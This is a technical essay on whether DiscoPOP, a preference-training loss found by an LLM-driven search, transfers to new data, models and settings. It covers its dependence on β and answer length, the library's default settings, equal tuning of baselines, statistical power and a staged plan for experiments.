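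| Answer length | ρ | DiscoPOP's slope | DPO's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | +0.030 | −0.025 |
| 500 tokens | 5 | −0.037 | −0.022 |

DPO also depends on length, but only mildly here, and it never changes direction, whereas DiscoPOP does so at 144 tokens in this example. A search on dialogue, where many answers are hundreds of tokens long, would mostly have tested the DiscoPOP loss outside the interval. On a dataset of one-line answers, many more pairs could stay inside it, and at the same β the loss could fail because the answers are short, whatever their subject.

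The model and the training settings matter for the same reason. A higher learning rate, more updates or a model whose probabilities shift more easily would spread ρ over a wider range, so pairs would leave the interval sooner, while training that changes the model less would keep them there longer. Changing model family could therefore help or harm DiscoPOP even if the new model has the same number of parameters. The losses learned on the simulated ant had a related weakness, since their inputs on language models were far outside the range of their search.

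Hugging Face lists two remedies for DPO's sensitivity to length. One gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the shorter one's length, which wouldn't help DiscoPOP when both answers are long or both are short. The other divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, which would make the size of ρ comparable across lengths, but the constants would have to change too. At β = 0.05, a pair would pass the upper end of the interval only if ρ per token exceeded 1.44, so almost every pair would stay inside. For answers of about 200 tokens, β would have to be 200 times larger, or 10, to restore the original scale.

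The choice of version then matters a lot. At β = 10, the published form's interval runs from −0.012 to 0.007 per token, which is the same as before for a 200-token answer. With GPT-4's code, ρ would be so small that σ(ρ) would stay close to 0.5 for every pair, and the loss would become an even mixture of the logistic and exponential losses. That mixture is CELL, a separate loss found in the same search, which did worse than DPO on all four AlpacaEval measures.

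Retuning β for a larger model could also cause trouble. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for DPO on dialogue was 0.003 with an 8B Llama model. At that value, the published form's interval would stretch from ρ = −40 to ρ = 24, compared with −5.3 to 4.6 for GPT-4's code. The failure on film reviews at β = 0.01 suggests that the published form would be risky at 0.003, although longer answers would also spread ρ more widely. If someone tunes DiscoPOP over the range that suits DPO, it may do badly at the values where DPO does best.

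### Does the interval do any good?

The interval causes trouble, but removing it might worsen DiscoPOP's results. CELL gives some indication of how much, because it has the same two parts as DiscoPOP but fixes the weight at 0.5, and so has no interval. The two losses had almost the same MT-Bench score, but DiscoPOP did better on all eight AlpacaEval and summarization measures. It led by 7.7 points in the length-controlled win rate against the starting model and by 8.2 points in the length-controlled comparison with human summaries.

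Each loss had only one training run per task, but these gaps are more than twice the difference between the two DPO models on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the changing weight helps. That weight also contains the scale left over from the search, so the apparently useful part of DiscoPOP is the part most likely to need adjusting elsewhere. The comparison doesn't show that the interval helps, because CELL also treats pairs outside it differently. For wrongly ranked pairs, CELL keeps half the weight on the exponential loss, which grows very fast, while DiscoPOP switches to the logistic loss.

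Lu and colleagues defend the interval, which held 1.35% of the film-review pairs after training, on the grounds that it catches pairs with noisy labels. This is plausible because training on the other pairs would not consistently raise the ρ of a pair that is mislabeled or has equally good answers, so such a pair would settle at the minimum.

The comparison of sentiment scores doesn't really test this, though, because it uses the absolute difference between the two answers' scores and so ignores which answer was more positive. It can identify pairs that are hard to tell apart but not pairs with the wrong label. Keeping the sign would have shown how many of the trapped pairs had a chosen answer that was less positive than the rejected one.

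Even a filter that works on film reviews would be specific to a certain answer length and β. With answers ten times as long, ordinary variation between tokens would spread the ρ of ambiguous pairs over a wider range, so fewer of them would fall in an interval 3.8 units wide. At β = 0.01, the same mechanism apparently caught the whole model. Catching 1.35% of the pairs is a small benefit compared with that risk, unless those pairs do unusual damage under DPO.

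### Batch size and a missing β

Other losses from the search have the same kind of problem as DiscoPOP. The researchers report that GPT-4's code for five of the seven catalogued losses used ρ somewhere without first multiplying it by β. The exceptions are CELL and PADLL. PADLL checks only whether ρ is negative, and multiplying ρ by a positive β doesn't change its sign.

The code for another loss, PFL, left out β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1, twenty times the value that the other losses used. This may partly explain why PFL had the lowest plain win rates of the seven losses on both AlpacaEval and summarization. Its poor results on those tasks are weak evidence of how the same shape would perform with a sensible β.

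Two of the losses, DBAQL and AQFL, also depend on the number of pairs that each GPU processes at once, which was two in the search. DBAQL weights its logistic part by σ(variance of ρ in the batch). Suppose that ρ is normally distributed across the dataset with a variance of 4. With two pairs per batch, the measured variance is below 1 in about 38% of batches, and the weight in those batches is between 0.5 and 0.73. With 64 pairs, the measured variance is nearly always close to 4 and the weight is about 0.98, so the loss is almost DPO with a slightly larger β. With one pair, the variance is undefined and the code fails.

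A user who copies DBAQL's formula, β and learning rate exactly could therefore still train with a different loss by using GPUs with more memory. DiscoPOP avoids this because it computes the loss for each pair separately.

### The defaults in TRL

Hugging Face's TRL implements the published form of the loss, with a setting called `discopop_tau` that defaults to 0.05. GPT-4's code has no such constant. However, TRL's default for β is 0.1, which suits DPO as its inventors ran it but isn't the value from the search.

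Someone who selects DiscoPOP in TRL and changes nothing else therefore doesn't get frozen transfer, because the interval is half as wide as in the search and the starting slope is twice as steep. Someone who instead took the loss from the model's download page and set β to 0.1 would get a starting slope about 46 times smaller than in TRL, because the two parts of GPT-4's formula almost cancel at that value. Both users would report a result for "DiscoPOP with β = 0.1", even though their losses differ.

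TRL also defaults to a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and three passes through the data, while the search used 5 × 10⁻⁷ and two passes. TRL starts at the full learning rate by default, but the search raised it gradually over the first tenth of training. These differences should move ρ farther and faster, which might help pairs leave the interval. β = 0.1 was also among the values that worked on film reviews, so the defaults aren't obviously harmful. But they are a new setting, so a poor result with them wouldn't be evidence against the loss that Lu's team tested.

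TRL users can get either version. Setting `discopop_tau` equal to β turns βρ/τ back into ρ, which restores GPT-4's code at any β. Setting it above about 0.11 removes the interval at every β, for the same reason that GPT-4's code has no interval above that value. TRL also clips gradients by default, which may or may not prevent the collapse at high β.

### Multiplying by β first

For future searches, Lu and colleagues propose making the language model multiply ρ by β before doing anything else with it. The simplest way would be to give the function βρ as its only input. A search could also quickly test each candidate by doubling β and halving every log-ratio, and reject it if the loss changes. AutoPref has a similar check for changes in the scale of costs. Lu and colleagues' search already returned error messages to GPT-4 and asked for a new attempt, so GPT-4 could try to fix a promising candidate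 that failed the test.

This would have prevented the confusion over the two versions. It would also have made the comparison with PFL fairer, because PFL's score would have reflected its shape at the same β as the other candidates. The rule would also let a user change β knowing that this would only stretch the curve in ρ.

But the rule wouldn't make a loss work at every β. The published form of DiscoPOP already follows it, and that form failed on film reviews at β = 0.01, 2.5 and 5. The search tested its constant of 0.05 at only one scale. If answers become ten times shorter, βρ becomes about ten times smaller, and the rule doesn't adjust the loss for this change in the data.

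A stronger remedy would be to train each promising candidate at several values of β. Testing all of the roughly 100 candidates at three values would have increased the search from 400 to 1,200 GPU-hours, but testing only the leading ones would avoid most of that increase. The researchers also suggest losses with several constants that can be tuned separately. For DiscoPOP, these would be β, which sets the scale of the whole curve, and τ, which sets how large βρ has to be before the exponential part dominates.

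## How to find out why a transfer failed

A new model trained with DiscoPOP might do no better than one trained with DPO for several reasons. DiscoPOP may never have had a real advantage, its constants may not suit the new data, or a larger model may learn the preferences equally well under either loss. One failed trial isn't enough to identify the reason, because a new setting usually changes several things at once. A better experiment starts in the setting used for the search and changes one thing at a time, first the random seeds, then the judge and prompts, the preference data, the model family and finally the model size.

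Such an experiment would settle much of the dispute about discovered losses. If the advantage persists through every change with frozen constants, the optimistic view of Lu and colleagues is right. If it persists only with retuning, the formula transfers but a library's default constants don't. If it disappears on new data even with careful tuning, that would favor a separate search for each task. If there is no advantage when the researchers rerun the search setting, or none once they tune DPO equally carefully, the skeptics are right about that loss. To test whether a principle transfers better than a formula, the researchers would have to add a hand-designed loss based on the discovered one.

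### Equal tuning

Each setting needs four sets of runs: the discovered loss with frozen constants, the discovered loss retuned, and the same two for DPO. Frozen DPO uses the constants that worked best for it in the search setting. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) applied a similar rule to training methods that set their own learning rate, comparing them only with baselines that also weren't tuned for the particular task. The methods did not generalize significantly better than conventional ones in that comparison. Without the frozen DPO runs, a failure caused by old constants could be blamed on the discovered formula. For example, if both frozen losses score 3 points below tuned DPO, the old constants are a problem for both losses.

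For the retuned runs, both losses should get the same number of trials, such as the 24 or more that Gorbatovski and colleagues gave each loss in their main experiments. DiscoPOP has an additional hyperparameter to tune, τ, so with 24 trials its grid would be coarser.

Published comparisons often fall short of this. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes searching for constants mainly on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and reusing them on larger ones. Its math experiments included a hyperparameter search only for the paper's own two methods. Research on LoRA has the same problem. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that fewer than 30% of 64 studies of LoRA variants had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, all ten reached peak scores within 1% to 2% of each other, but at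 learning rates that could differ tenfold.

A method's advantage sometimes remains after equal tuning. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a new fine-tuning method still led by 0.7 to 1.0 points after five learning rates were tried for each baseline.

The constants inside a preference loss can matter more than the learning rate. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), changing one constant from 1 to 1/100 raised a model's win rate from 2.4% to 23.5%. The starting model's win rate was 15.1%.

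The measure used for tuning also matters. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tuned each loss separately at four model sizes, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, which is good practice. But it chose constants by how accurately the model ranked held-out pairs, and this always favored the smallest β tested, 0.01. DiscoPOP ranked such pairs less accurately than DPO but scored higher on MT-Bench, so this measure could pick poor constants for DiscoPOP. Tuning on answer quality, with prompts not used in the final test, would be safer. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, the grid should be extended.

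Tuning also introduces a winner's curse. The best of 24 equally good configurations will score, on average, about 1.95 standard deviations above their true mean by chance, so the final comparison needs new training runs with the chosen constants.

### Five changes

The first step is to retrain DiscoPOP and DPO with many new seeds in the original search setting. If DiscoPOP's lead disappears, its original score was probably selection noise, and it had no real advantage to transfer. A search could reduce this risk by retraining its finalists before choosing one. If the lead holds across seeds but disappears when β and the learning rate are tuned for DPO, DiscoPOP beat a weak baseline.

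Next, the researchers keep these trained models and change only the judge and the prompts. They should try the old judge on new prompts and a new judge on the old prompts, because a loss can be fitted to either the judge or the prompts. In the Mistral 7B results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO scored higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval with length control (24.5% to 23.1%) but lower on ArenaHard (15.9% to 22.3%), a benchmark of difficult user requests. SimPO also had the higher AlpacaEval win rate without length control, so answer length may explain part of the reversal. A search for losses could have chosen a different winner depending on which benchmark it used.

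The new judge has to be accurate as well as different. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 training algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter model, using 200 prompts per comparison and a judge that was right about 70% of the time. By the usual formula, 200 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate, where 50% is a tie. But if the judge's errors are random, a true win rate of p is measured as 0.3 + 0.4p, so the true rate has to be 75% to be measured as 60%. A real advantage of a few points would go undetected with such a judge.

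The third step changes only the preference data. Switching to another public dataset changes the labels, answer lengths and subjects together, so controlled changes to one dataset are more informative. The researchers can flip 10%, 20% and 30% of its labels, and separately train on its shortest and longest pairs. They should also record the spread of ρ during training, which takes almost no extra work. If the advantage disappears on short answers but returns when β is raised until βρ has its old spread, the loss's constants were tied to the length of the answers in the search. If the advantage instead grows with the share of flipped labels, even after retuning, the loss helps specifically with noisy data, and the search should have included datasets with different amounts of noise.

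The next change is to the model family, for example from Gemma 7B to Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, with the same supervised fine-tuning data. The frozen runs are especially easy to misread here. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) tried four values of β and chose 0.01 for a Llama 3.1 8B model but 0.05 for Mistral 7B. A loss tested with β frozen at 0.05 could fail on the Llama model because of β alone.

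Model size is the last factor to test because it takes the most compute and its results are the hardest to interpret. The models should come from one family, in at least three or four sizes, with separate tuning for each size. If the loss's advantage falls steadily as models get larger, larger models may gain less from its particular shape, which is a true scale effect, or the baseline may have risen toward the best score the data allow.

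If the loss passes all five steps but fails in a real application, two or more changes may be harmful only when combined. Making half of the changes at a time would narrow down which ones.

### From pattern to cause

| What happens to the advantage | Likely cause | Another possible cause | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes with new seeds | Selection noise | Different software or hardware | Repeat both losses with the original code |
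| Vanishes when DPO gets tuning | Weak baseline | A lucky DPO configuration | Retrain that configuration with new seeds |
| Vanishes with a new judge | Fit to the benchmark | The old judge liked longer answers | Use the old judge with length control |
| Vanishes when frozen, returns when retuned | Constants tied to the search | Luck in tuning | Retrain the tuned losses with new seeds |
| Grows with label noise | Resistance to wrong labels | More pairs with nearly equal answers | Flip labels without changing the pairs |
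| Changes with answer length | Scale of ρ | Different subjects in long and short answers | Adjust β to give βρ the same spread |
| Shrinks steadily with size | Scale effect | Rising baseline, or constants that don't suit the size | Use a harder task; retune at the largest size |

The last row is the most contentious, and the best evidence on it comes from optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the standard optimizer. Tuning one constant in a popular AdamW recipe made it twice as fast, which erased much of the speedup that earlier papers had claimed for their own optimizers. The best remaining speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times with 1.2 billion. One of the ten was Lion, which an automated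 search had discovered. After tuning, Lion was in a group whose average speedup was below 1.2 times. It needed about six times as much weight decay as AdamW, so comparing the two with the same constants would have been unfair.

This looks like a scale effect, but Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute it to incorrect hyperparameter scaling. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules that depend on the model's dimensions, three of the newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the speedup soon vanished. Wen's team had tuned directly only up to about 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated the constants to 1.2 billion, so both explanations remain possible. Tuning a preference loss directly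 at the largest size would show which explanation applies to it.

Testing for a rising baseline requires a different method, because retuning can't create room for improvement. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that the CISPO loss reached a much higher final score than an older loss, DAPO, in their early recipe for reinforcement learning. Improving the rest of the recipe made CISPO less necessary, since switching back to DAPO then left the final score about the same, although it made training less efficient.

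If a preference loss regains its advantage on a harder task at the same model size, the baseline was near its ceiling on the original task. This test can mislead if the harder task is too hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise and pointwise losses differ mainly at intermediate difficulty, so it is better to test several levels of difficulty than one.

### How many runs

When two losses get n runs each, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, the true difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives

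n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

Li reported a standard deviation of 2.27 points for DPO. With that much variation, five runs per loss can detect a difference of about 4 points, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 81 runs per loss. The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples because a t-test has to estimate σ from the same few runs. With a t-test, the difference that five runs per loss can detect rises to about 4.6 points.

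The value of σ is uncertain, because five runs with a standard deviation of 2.27 are compatible with a true σ anywhere from 1.4 to 6.5. The three DPO runs that Li repeated after fixing the seeds have a standard deviation of 0.75. The paper's figure is 0.61 because it was calculated by dividing by three instead of two. If σ is 0.75, nine runs would be enough to detect a 1-point difference.

Testing many losses raises the bar, because the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold and so makes the 1.96 in the formula larger.

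| Losses compared with DPO | Threshold | Runs per loss for 1 point, σ = 2.27 | Same, σ = 0.75 | Smallest difference 5 runs detect, σ = 2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 81 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.0071 | 129 | 14 | 5.1 |
| 19 | 0.0026 | 153 | 17 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 193 | 21 | 6.2 |

Naming one loss before the experiment begins keeps the researchers in the top row.

Showing that an advantage has changed takes twice as many runs as showing that it exists, because it requires comparing four noisy averages instead of two. An advantage that is significant in the search setting but not in the target setting may still be the same size in both.

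DiscoPOP's 1.84-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is the lead most worth testing. The 3.46-point gap between the two DPO models suggests a σ of about 2.4 there, though one pair of models gives only a rough estimate. With that σ, the formula gives 28 runs per loss to confirm the lead, and 56 per loss in each setting to show that it has disappeared.

To evaluate the search rather than a single loss, a researcher can treat the losses as the sample. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with their four pairwise and four pointwise losses. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and on the 8B model the division into pairwise and pointwise losses gave the largest gap, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. A similar test with four discovered and four hand-designed losses could show whether the search tends to produce losses that transfer, provided nobody chose the four discovered losses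 by their results on the test.

### Can small models stand in for large ones?

If losses ranked in the same order on small models as on large ones, most of the large-model runs would be unnecessary. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures this agreement with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of options that rank in the same order at both sizes. Guessing would give 50%. The table applies decision accuracy to the published scores for preference training.

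| Comparison | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B and 7B, five methods, strict answer format | 1 of 10 |
| Same, lenient format | 4 of 10 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 3B and 8B, a pairwise against a pointwise loss | 14 of 16, with 2 ties |
| Same, two pairwise losses | 2 of 6 |

In Li's study, which didn't tune the losses, predictions from the small model were worse than guessing. With tuning, results at 3B correctly predicted which kind of loss would do better at 8B, even though the gaps at 3B were tiny, but they couldn't rank the good losses against each other. A discovered loss with an advantage of a point or two would be similarly hard to rank, so tests on a small model could rule out a bad candidate but probably couldn't confirm a slightly better one.

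One reason for caution is that post-training affects small and large models differently. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) finds that it mainly teaches models of 3 to 4 billion parameters basic skills they lack, such as forming tool calls correctly. In the largest models tested, it mainly pushes success rates on individual tasks toward 0 or 1. A loss that performs best at 3B because it teaches formatting quickly may not help a model that already formats its answers well.

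Predictions do work well for a single method. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a curve to models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict training at 72 billion. Khatri and colleagues predicted the later part of a run from its beginning, with the model and data fixed. They fitted the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of problems solved, C the compute used, R₀ the starting score and A the final ceiling. B sets how steeply the score rises, and C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has arrived. A fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the next 8,000. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings, so comparing them at a small budget would have picked the wrong one. But three repeats of the same run put the error in A at about 0.02, or 2 percentage points, which is as large as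 the advantage at issue for DiscoPOP.

Using a very small learning rate helps small models predict how pretraining datasets will rank on larger ones, but it would not help compare preference losses. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 training datasets with a 125-million-parameter model. At the usual learning rate, the ranking disagreed badly with that of tuned 1-billion-parameter models. At a very small learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. With a preference loss, a very small learning rate keeps ρ close to 0 for every pair, so the gradient is about β · f′(0) · ∇ρ, which differs between DPO, IPO and SLiC only in size. Under Adam, these three losses would look almost identical, and DiscoPOP, whose f′(0) has the opposite sign, would train the model in the wrong direction.

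Small models are more useful for narrowing the range of constants. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a large model with the help of a small one and shorter training runs. This could greatly reduce the compute needed to retune a loss for transfer, but the last few values of β still need trials at full size. Otherwise, poor results from constants that suit the small model could again be mistaken for a scale effect.

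### What to run first

One run with a 7B model on the DiscoPOP search's data takes about four GPU-hours. For each of two losses, a setting needs 56 frozen runs, 24 tuning runs and 56 runs with the tuned constants. That makes 272 runs per setting, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. The search setting, one new dataset and one new model family would together take about 3,300 GPU-hours, or roughly $10,000 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour. If GPU-hours rise in proportion to model size, adding 14B and 72B models would bring the total to about 16,600, mostly because of the 72B model. That is slightly more than Gorbatovski and colleagues used for their whole project.

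A university group should begin with ten runs each of DiscoPOP and DPO in the search setting, which would take about 80 GPU-hours and cost about $240. With these twenty runs, the true σ lies between about 0.75 and 1.5 times the estimate, which is precise enough to plan the remaining runs. The group should choose the final number of runs from σ alone. If it keeps adding runs until the lead looks significant, it will find false advantages too often.

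The next step is to try new judges and prompts, because this requires no training. After that comes tuning DPO in the search setting, which takes 24 runs and about 96 GPU-hours. If the lead is gone by then, the later steps can't explain its loss, so the group can stop. If it remains, a short-answer dataset is a good choice for the first frozen trial on new data, since a definite prediction for short answers can be derived from DiscoPOP's formula.

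A company with a 72B model to train mainly needs to know whether DiscoPOP helps that model, so it can start by testing there. It should try a few values of β at full size and give DPO the same amount of tuning. If DiscoPOP fails, the company needs to go back to the original setting and find out why only if it wants to run another search.
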